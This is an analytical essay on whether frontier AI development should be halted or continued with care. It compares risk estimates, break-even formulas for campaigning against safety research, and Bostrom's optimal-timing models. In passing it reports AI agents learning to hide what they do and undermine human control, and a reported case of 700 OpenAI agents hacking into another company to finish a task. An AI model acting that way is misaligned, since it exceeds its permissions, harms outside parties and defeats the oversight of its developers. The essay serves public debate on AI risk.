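# Halting AI development or continuing with care: how much the level of risk decides, and how much feasibility and tractability do

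## How is the level of risk supposed to choose the strategy?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, currently the large models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the people who build these systems, and many who study them, believe that a later generation could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Some who believe this want to stop building more capable systems, at least for a time, while others want to keep building them with much more safety work. A common way to choose between these courses is to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, then pick the one that suits that probability.

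People in the field call that number P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Here it means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In everyday usage, some people mean literal extinction, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so a figure means little unless the outcome and period are stated. The level of risk differs slightly from P(doom) because it is the probability of AI catastrophe if development continues on its present course. Someone who feels sure that governments will intervene in time can have a low P(doom) and still think the present course very dangerous.

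A halt stops the development of more capable frontier AI, with or without a set end. It is global if it binds every actor able to build such systems, and unilateral if one actor stops alone. A pause is a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary. A slowdown is deliberately slower development. Careful development means continuing to build more capable AI while investing in safety research, testing and safeguards.

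Axios describes two broad paths to an AI catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. They could lose control because developers do not know how to guarantee that a trained system pursues the goals they intended, and checking gets harder as the system gets smarter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* gives two more reasons for worry from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Training by reward can teach AI agents to gather resources, hide what they are doing and undermine human control. And once AI does AI research, each improvement may speed up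 the next, until the result is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In a milder case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### The rule and its arithmetic

The rule is to proceed if the level of risk is low, proceed carefully if it is middling, and halt if it is very high. A reasonable calculation supports this rule.

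Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units of whatever people care about. Suppose also that careful development would cause a loss of 1 unit, in money and delay, and halve the risk, while a halt would cause a loss of 10 units and remove the risk entirely. These numbers are invented to show the pattern. If the level of risk is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* from simply proceeding, 1 + 50*p* from careful development, and 10 from a halt. Proceeding therefore has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 2%, careful development when *p* is between 2% and 18%, and a halt when *p* is above 18%.

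| Level of risk | Expected loss: proceed | Expected loss: careful development | Expected loss: halt | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | Proceed |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 10 | Careful development |
| 50% | 50 | 26 | 10 | Halt |

Bands like these tend to appear whenever the more drastic course has greater downsides and removes more risk, unless the middle course removes so little risk for its downsides that another course is always better. This is the strongest form of the rule because it depends only on those downsides and on the assumption that each course removes the share of risk given in the example, not on panic or complacency.

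### Who reasons this way

Anthropic published the best-known version of this argument in March 2023. It is old now, but it sets out the reasoning unusually clearly. Anthropic sorted possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. This difficulty is not quite the same as the probability of catastrophe, but for a given amount of effort, a harder problem carries more risk.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, safety failures are very unlikely to cause catastrophe because techniques that already existed in 2023 largely suffice, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly bring forward the benefits of AI, and the company might turn to other dangers, such as shifts of power between states. In the intermediate scenarios, AI development could plausibly lead to catastrophe,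 but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job is then to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company would collect the evidence and warn others. For a "near-pessimistic" case, Anthropic considered putting the world's collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

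This scheme is hard to apply for two reasons. First, Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. If so, the level of risk may become clear only when it is too late to choose a strategy based on it. Second, the intermediate scenario covers a wide range of risk. Enough focused work can prevent catastrophe there, but Anthropic gave no figure for how likely that work is to succeed in time. Someone who finds even a 1% chance of extinction intolerable would favor halting in nearly all of the intermediate scenarios.

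People who think the risk is high do choose a strategy to match. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to halt AI development. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Christiano compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and wants them to slow down now. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the recommendation more sharply, as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) are ready.

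People make the same argument on the internet forums where much of this debate takes place, usually by saying that a 1% chance of doom and a 99% chance require opposite policies. They argue that at 1%, regulation against rare disasters is worth having, but a broad pause would destroy more value than it protects. At 99%, they think stopping is right even if an appalling number of people die whom the technology might have saved.

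Others on the same forums reply that the two probabilities call for the same policy. They are usually longtermists, people who give great weight to the interests of all future generations. For them, a 1% chance of losing the entire future is ample reason to wait a few decades. In the worked example, if the catastrophe is a hundred times worse, at 10,000 units, and everything else stays the same, the probability above which a halt has the lowest expected loss falls from 18% to 0.18%. Both 1% and 99% are above that threshold. A few people would go further and forbid any system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. So two people can accept the rule and agree on the probability but disagree about a halt, because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

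### Why a halt seems to need a large danger

Most people who find the rule natural are thinking of the downsides of a halt. Anthropic compared the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and a halt would postpone any benefits of a change that large. The Los Angeles Times notes that AI already helps to settle old mathematical problems and speeds up scientific discovery. People who are ill now would wait longer for any treatments that came out of such work. Enforcing the halt would also cost money and restrict liberty.

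The losses from a halt begin on the first day and are close to certain, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is uncertain and nobody has seen one like it. City officials do not order an evacuation over a slight chance of a storm, and it seems reasonable to ask for at least as much evidence before stopping a whole technology. Careful development seems to sacrifice little, since it keeps most of the benefits, and much of what it requires (testing, security, research into how models work) would be worth doing even if the risk were quite low.

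### How far apart the estimates are

To use the rule, somebody has to supply the number, and published figures run from under 1% to over 90%.

The low figures come mostly from forecasting panels. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. The institute also collects such forecasts from AI models. For a death toll of roughly a billion, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports model forecasts of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

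Researchers who answer a broader question give higher numbers. AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5%. In the next survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median doubled to 10% and the mean was about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

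Some people within the companies are more worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. Christiano went further in November 2026, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in the first of a series of public lectures in Toronto. The transcript, in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and humans can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and regards the loss of self-government as a disaster even if they did not. Christiano gave no probability for a takeover within three years in the lecture, but two months earlier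 had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, figures that Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports alongside the lecture.

These estimates differ partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. Christiano's estimate includes a takeover that kills nobody, while the expert panel's does not. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the 25% figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but Axios reports it as the top of a range for "a catastrophic outcome".

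The estimates also assume different conditions, which matters more for the rule. MIRI's 90% is an estimate for a world in which governments do not act. Some members of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so their low figures already include a forecast that somebody will respond. It would be circular to cite such a figure as proof that no response is needed. The rule depends on the level of risk on the present course, and many of the published numbers are not estimates of that.

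Estimates would probably still differ widely even if everyone answered the same question. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, gives 10% to 20% and calls such estimates wild guesses. Christiano says that any number here expresses a subjective opinion. Harford explains that forecasters normally improve by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Serious people support each of three risk levels that lead to different strategies under the worked example's invented thresholds: 1% means proceed, the researchers' median of 10% means careful development, and Christiano's even odds mean halt.

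### Four objections

Better forecasts might eventually narrow that gap, but the rule has another weakness that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability. The worked example assumed that a halt would remove all of the risk and careful development would remove half, whatever anyone else did. Four objections concern those two assumptions and whether the size of the risk can settle a choice that also depends on how much of it each strategy would remove.

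The first objection concerns feasibility, the probability that a serious effort to bring about a halt produces one that works. If a global halt is nearly unattainable, working for it may remove little risk even when the danger is extreme. The second concerns counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If one company stops alone, another may take its place. The third concerns race dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to go faster and take more risk because rivals may get there first. This pressure could keep some of them building while the more cautious ones stop. The last concerns tractability, or how much risk a given amount of further effort or time removes. Careful development might reduce even a high risk to a tolerable level if safety research moves quickly, but a moderate risk could be reason enough for a long wait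 if it moves slowly.

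## What has to be compared, if not the level of risk?

The choice depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk, which is the risk without the halt minus the risk with it. The level of risk alone isn't enough to calculate this. Suppose the risk is 60%, and a halt would leave it at 60% because development would move somewhere else. The halt would achieve nothing. Now suppose the risk is 5% and a halt would bring it down to 1%. Anyone who would accept the delay in return for a reduction of four percentage points should want that halt.

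The earlier worked example avoided this problem only by assuming what share of the risk each course removes. Without that assumption, two people who both put the risk at 60% can disagree about a halt, and two others can both want one even if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 70%.

### A pause that takes the risk from 5% to 4%

Lukas Gloor made this argument in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gloor put the risk of ruin at 70% but deliberately did not base the argument on that figure. Some critics had said that a pause was so extreme that only very high confidence in disaster could justify it. Gloor answered that the key question is whether pausing lowers the risk. In Gloor's view, a five-year pause that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would be worthwhile, even though some people would die during it whom faster progress might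 have saved.

Gloor thought this was clear, but it depends on how much a year of delay matters. A five-year pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point lowers it by 0.2 points for each year of delay. Proposals for the reduction needed to justify a year's delay range from 0.1 points, which would make Gloor's pause worthwhile, to a full point, which would not. The higher figure is not absurd, since about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, or roughly 3.5% over five years. Someone who counts only people now alive, and who expects advanced AI to prevent more than about a third of those deaths, would expect the pause to lose more lives than it saves. Gloor's conclusion is much easier to accept for someone who also cares about later generations.

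One respondent objected that many sceptics would not accept even a 5% risk. The argument still works at lower levels of risk, but only within limits, because a pause cannot remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 0.5%, even a perfect pause would lower it by only half a percentage point.

Another forum user, titotal, raised the problem of timing with a hypothetical: a huge campaign to stop the release of GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model, on the grounds that it might kill everyone. If the campaign failed and nothing terrible happened, and the same thing happened with GPT-6 and GPT-7, pausing would be a joke by the time a truly dangerous system arrived, and nobody could use it. So titotal would not have supported a pause movement in 2024 even at a 5% risk, and would have waited for a significant chance of imminent danger. Gloor agreed that timing matters. A later forum essay, *AI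 pause*, argues instead that a pause now would make another one easier, because the machinery would exist and people would have seen that institutions can control a technology.

### What would be best, and what to work for

The timing objection doesn't challenge Gloor's comparison. A world that pauses and ends up at 4% risk is still better off than one that carries on at 5%, but titotal doubts that campaigning today would bring about the first world. People often confuse the question of which outcome would be best if somebody could choose it with the question of what a particular person, charity or government should work for, given that nobody can.

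In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the way they were then going about it. Karnofsky was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. If the decision had been his alone, he would have paused the whole world, with no general improvement of AI beyond the best existing systems, no more of the chips most useful for training them, and no research into better algorithms for the purpose. But he thought a campaign for that pause might produce only a partial one, and he was unsure whether a partial pause would be good.

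So Karnofsky put effort into responsible scaling policies instead, in which companies commit in advance to stopping under set conditions. People who thought the danger was small or distant could support these policies too, which made a broad coalition more likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has put numbers on the same split. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible futures by how hard the world tries to reduce that risk. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement to slow down, and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. Plan A is by far the best outcome, but Greenblatt concludes that most work should go into Plans C and D, because of how likely each plan is as well as how dangerous. Plans C and D require much less political will and depend heavily on the staff and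 leaders of AI companies.

### The break-even chance

A simple formula shows how high the chance of success has to be before campaigning is the better use of effort. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published model. Imagine a group of people who can spend the next few years either campaigning for a halt or doing technical safety research. Let

- *F* be the risk of catastrophe if they campaign and fail,
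- *H* be the risk under a working halt,
- *S* be the risk if they do safety research instead,
- *c* be the cost of the delay, in points of risk (someone who would accept one extra point of risk to avoid the delay sets *c* at 1),
- *q* be the chance that the campaign succeeds.

If the group campaigns, it gets a halt with probability *q* and fails with probability 1 − *q*. Counting the delay as if it were risk, the expected total is *q*(*H* + *c*) + (1 − *q*)*F*. Safety research gives *S*. Campaigning is therefore better when

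*q*(*H* + *c*) + (1 − *q*)*F* < *S*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*F* − *S*) / (*F* − *H* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance, the feasibility above which working for a halt reduces risk more than the best alternative use of the same effort. The top of the fraction is what the group loses by campaigning and failing instead of doing research. The bottom is what it gains if the campaign succeeds rather than fails. If the bottom is zero or negative, the risk removed by the halt doesn't outweigh the harm from the delay, and no chance of success is high enough to justify the campaign.

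In a high-risk example, the level of risk is 60%, and a failed campaign for a halt raises it to 60.5%, perhaps by provoking a backlash. A halt would lower the risk to 20%, and safety research would lower it to 58%. Ignoring the cost of delay, the campaign's break-even chance of success is 2.5 divided by 40.5, or about 6.2%. In a low-risk example, the risk is 5% after a failed campaign, 2% under a halt and 4.8% with safety research, so the break-even chance is 0.2 divided by 3, or about 6.7%.

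| Case | *F* | *H* | *S* | Break-even, *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 point | *c* = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60.5% | 20% | 58% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Low risk | 5% | 2% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 10% | No chance is enough |

If delay does no harm, someone who puts the risk at 60% and someone who puts it at 5% need almost the same confidence in a campaign for a halt before they join it. This is because safety research removes a similar share of the risk in both cases, and so does a halt. If safety research removes a share *s* of the risk, a halt removes a share *h*, and a failed campaign does no harm, the break-even chance of success is *s*/*h*, whatever the level of risk. In the low-risk case, this is 4% divided by 60%, or about 7%.

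The level of risk matters again once delay is counted. With a level *L*, the break-even chance becomes *s*/(*h* − *c*/*L*), so it depends on how large the loss from delay is compared with the risk. A loss of one point hardly matters against a risk of 60 but is a fifth of a risk of 5. At three points, the loss cancels the whole benefit of the low-risk halt, so no campaign for it can beat research that does some good. For someone who values each year of delay at a full point, a five-year halt loses five points, which rules out the low-risk halt but raises the high-risk break-even chance only to about 7%.

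The level of risk also affects how much the choice matters. If a campaign has a 10% chance of success and delay does no harm, campaigning beats research at either level of risk, by about 1.6 points in the high-risk case and by 0.1 points in the low-risk case. So only someone who thinks the risk is high has much reason to care which option the group picks.

For an individual or a small group, *q* should be roughly the difference they make to the chance of a halt. If there is already a 5% chance that governments will agree to a halt, and a new campaign raises it to 8%, *q* for that campaign should be only the extra three percentage points. Otherwise every campaigner could take credit for the whole chance of success.

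### Points, ratios and odds

A forum post called *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues more broadly that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and other risks seem less likely than that to cause one. On this view, knowing where the probability lies between 1% and 99% would change little. A researcher who sets priorities disagreed in the replies, saying they would rather have reliable figures than billions of dollars for risk reduction.

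The post challenges readers to name a project they would rule out at a risk of 1–10% but include at 90–99%. A halt can be such a project. If delay does three points of harm, the halt in the table cannot be worthwhile at a 5% risk, but at 60% it needs only a 6.7% chance of success. The post's claim is more convincing for safety research, which causes little delay and is worth doing at most levels of risk.

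A comment under the post rightly focuses on how much anyone can change the risk rather than on its level, but the arithmetic in its example is wrong. It treats a fall in risk from 10% to 1% as equal to a fall from 99% to 90% because both supposedly multiply the expected value of the future by ten. If that value is proportional to the chance of survival, only the second fall multiplies it by ten.

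| Fall in risk | Points removed | Chance of survival | Survival multiplied by | Risk divided by | Odds of catastrophe divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 9 | 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 99% to 90% | 9 | 1% to 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The comment's conclusion still holds after the correction. Both changes raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points, so they are equally valuable if survival is worth the same in both worlds.

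The last column uses odds, the probability that the catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a risk of 99% is odds of 99 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and halving the odds removes one "bit" of risk. Some safety researchers like to measure progress in bits because people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree on how many bits an advance removes. A research breakthrough might lower an optimist's estimate from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The first drop is ten percentage points and the second is one, but both roughly halve the odds.

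This comes from a simple model in which AI turns out safe if the quality of safety research passes some threshold, and people's uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. Each unit of extra quality then shifts the log-odds of a safe outcome by the same amount, wherever the threshold lies.

Anyone choosing between strategies still has to convert bits back into percentage points of survival, because a point is worth the same at every level of risk. One bit, by contrast, removes half a point of risk when the risk is 1%, nearly 17 points when it is 50%, and one point when it is 99%.

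The break-even chance changes somewhat if each option divides the odds by a fixed number, instead of removing a similar share of the risk whatever its level, as the two worked cases assumed. A halt that takes the risk from 60% to 20% divides the odds by 6, and research that takes it from 60% to 58% divides them by about 1.09. If failure and delay do no harm, the break-even chance is then about 9% at a risk of 5%, 5% at a risk of 60%, and 2% at a risk of 99%. When doom is nearly certain, small improvements in the odds barely lower the risk, so an unlikely halt looks better by comparison. The level of risk therefore does matter on this assumption, but the break-even chance falls by less than half as the risk grows twelvefold from 5% to 60%.

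### Risk given a policy

The formula needs a separate risk figure for each course of action, so a single P(doom) is not enough. A few people have published separate figures for each.

In an online argument about responsible scaling policies, one participant put the overall risk at 35%. The participant estimated that it would be 25% if an executive order paused the building of larger models in 2024, and 5% if a law passed that year set up a well-designed regulator that made companies argue for the safety of their systems. It would be 3% with a strong international pause that lasted ten years or more and also covered hardware. The participant warned that the numbers were rough. Taken at face value, they mean that the executive order lowers the risk by ten points, the regulator by thirty, and the international pause by only two more than the regulator. Someone with these views could think the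 risk very high and still prefer regulation to a pause, since regulation would presumably cause less delay.

Karnofsky guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and hardware and algorithms kept improving. So two people who both thought the danger was serious disagreed about whether much the same measure would help.

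The differences between such conditional figures also overstate a policy's effect. As the participant noted, a world with strong international coordination on AI is probably one where other things are going well too, and the 3% partly reflects those other things. Forcing the same pause on a less cooperative world would presumably achieve less.

More detailed estimates came out in 2026 with AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, calls this Plan A and recommends it but does not predict it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reproduces estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, a race at close to full speed. He has little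 confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than a race. Plan A is a slowdown with pauses in it, so its figures are only a rough guide to a halt.

The project's members do not expect Plan A to happen. Five of them put its chance at between 3% and 15%, and they give higher ranges for three of the alternatives, including the race. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". They add that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Greenblatt, who also worked on the scenario, has raised the estimate of takeover risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, while still putting it at about 45% under Plan D, according to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026).

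These estimates allow a rough comparison between campaigning and research. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A removes 0.47 points of takeover risk on Lifland's figures and 0.26 on Greenblatt's newer ones. A research project that would remove half a point therefore reduces risk more than a campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely, but less than one that makes it three points more likely. The comparison also depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Lifland puts the takeover risk at 55% if the United States regulates its own companies without a deal, so moving one percentage point of probability from that outcome to Plan A removes only 0.27 points.

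### Doing both

The break-even chance compares two uses of the same hour or dollar. People who worry about AI need not all make the same choice. The most promising campaigns and research projects presumably get people and money first, so each further person usually adds less. With a sensible split between campaigns and research, the next person could remove about as much risk by joining either. People's skills also differ, and a mathematician with no interest in politics may have a very low *q*.

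The two kinds of work can also make each other more effective. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that political will reduces risk partly by giving developers time to apply safety research. Its author runs a think tank that lobbies officials, and admits the conflict of interest. Research can also help build political will. The author shows a research paper on misaligned behavior by frontier models in every presentation to policymakers, because many of them do not yet believe such behavior is possible. In the formula, research like that can raise *q*, and research that developers can use during a halt lowers *H*.

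## How does the speed of safety research change how long to wait?

The risk that remains after a halt depends on how long the halt lasts and how fast safety researchers work. The break-even formula took that remaining risk as given. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long the wait should be. He imagines a decision-maker who can choose when to launch superintelligence and whose only goal is for people now alive to live as long as possible. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and warns that the paper does not by itself support any policy.

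### The choice between now and never

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence at once or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's yearly death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live about another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *p* therefore gives 1,400(1 − *p*) expected years, which exceeds 40 if *p* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

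A higher average lifespan does not make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same calculation would then favor killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading.

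### When to stop waiting

In reality there is a third option, which is to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let

- *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%),
- *m*₁ be the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%),
- *p* be the probability that a launch now would kill everyone,
- *k* be the rate at which safety research lowers *p*. If *k* is 0.1, roughly a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year.

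A launch now gives (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ expected years. Waiting one more year changes this in three ways. People get another year of ordinary life. The risk falls by about *kp*, which adds *kp*/*m*₁ years. But a fraction *m*₀ of people die before the launch, which loses *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

1 + *kp*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁,

which rearranges to

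*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

The right-hand side is a cutoff, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to it. This shortcut is not in the paper, but the calculus in Bostrom's first appendix gives the same formula.

Suppose the risk is 50%, so that launching now gives 700 expected years of life. Waiting a year loses 2.5% of that, or 17.5 years. If *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by about five percentage points over the year, which adds 70 expected years, so waiting is clearly better. If *k* is 0.01, the risk falls by only half a point, which adds 7 years, so launching now is better.

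| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | About 3 years |

The same level of risk can therefore call for no wait, a short wait or a long one, depending on how fast safety research goes. When research is very slow, people die during the wait and gain little safety. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, so the wait is short. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the speed of research, *k*, is about 0.08. If *k* is below about 0.024, there is no reason to wait.

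The cutoff does not depend on the starting risk, which only affects how long the risk takes to fall to the cutoff. If the starting risk is above the cutoff, doubling it adds about seven years to the wait when *k* is 0.1, but only about eight months when *k* is 1. With no safety progress, the cutoff is 97%, the same as in the choice between now and never.

Bostrom gives the best length of time to wait for a range of starting risks and speeds of safety progress. He measures progress as the percentage by which risk falls each year, so his 10% is slightly faster than a *k* of 0.1.

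| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

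This table has 31.4 years where the paper has 14.3, which is a misprint. A reader who recreated the model reported it in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula confirms the correction.

The level of risk still matters. In this table, a 5% risk never justifies waiting even a year. But at a 95% risk, the justified wait can be zero, two years or three decades, depending on how fast safety research moves.

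Two of the readers' other objections fail when checked against the formula. Repeating the calculation every year would not put off the launch for ever, as one reader worried, because the cutoff stays the same while the risk falls towards it. Even an infinite lifespan would shorten the 9.5-year wait only to 9.2 years, because a bigger benefit also justifies more care. Another reader had thought that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. By contrast, if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the wait at the same speed of safety research would be about 20 years. The short wait therefore depends on assuming that superintelligence would more or less end ageing, but hardly at all on how many centuries people would then live.

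### What people want from a longer life

The basic model treats every year of life as equally valuable, however distant or pleasant it is. Bostrom changes this in three steps, starting with discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. A 50% chance of the longer life is then worth less than the certainty of the ordinary one, so if safety research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

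The second step makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, which favors launching earlier. But with the same discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, no improvement in life, however large, would justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%.

The third step accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, but the basic model treats accepting and declining it as equally good. Bostrom uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics research.

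The table shows how the best wait from a 50% risk changes as he adds each step to the last.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

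People who disagree about these values can still agree on a launch date if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, the date depends almost entirely on their values. Risk aversion also makes less difference than one might expect. With all three steps included and risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that AI kills everyone is still about 21%.

How long a person should want to wait also depends on their age. On the crude assumption that each person faces a constant death rate, at a risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1, someone with 10 years left should want to launch almost at once, while someone with 80 years left should want to wait about 16 years. Bostrom adds that the poor and the ill also have less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would make the launch earlier.

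### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may not move at a steady speed. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers could then study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the system already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

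The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when the research slows down. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, so a starting risk of 50% would fall to about 26% by launch.

If the system is still ten years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years for any starting risk from 50% to 99%. But if the decision-maker could also speed up development, and the starting risk was 50%, it would be best to build the system now and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the model's assumption that the burst of progress will happen. Someone who expects no burst has much less reason to hurry towards the dangerous system.

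Medical progress without superintelligence would also change the answer. If the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause in the first scenario, with an initial risk of 50%, would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. A reader objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely such progress is, although it models the speed of safety research in detail. The objection is fair, because the case for haste depends on there being no other way to live much longer. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, that would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

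The decision-maker knows the starting risk in these versions, but not in Bostrom's most elaborate model, where it could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The best plan is then to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

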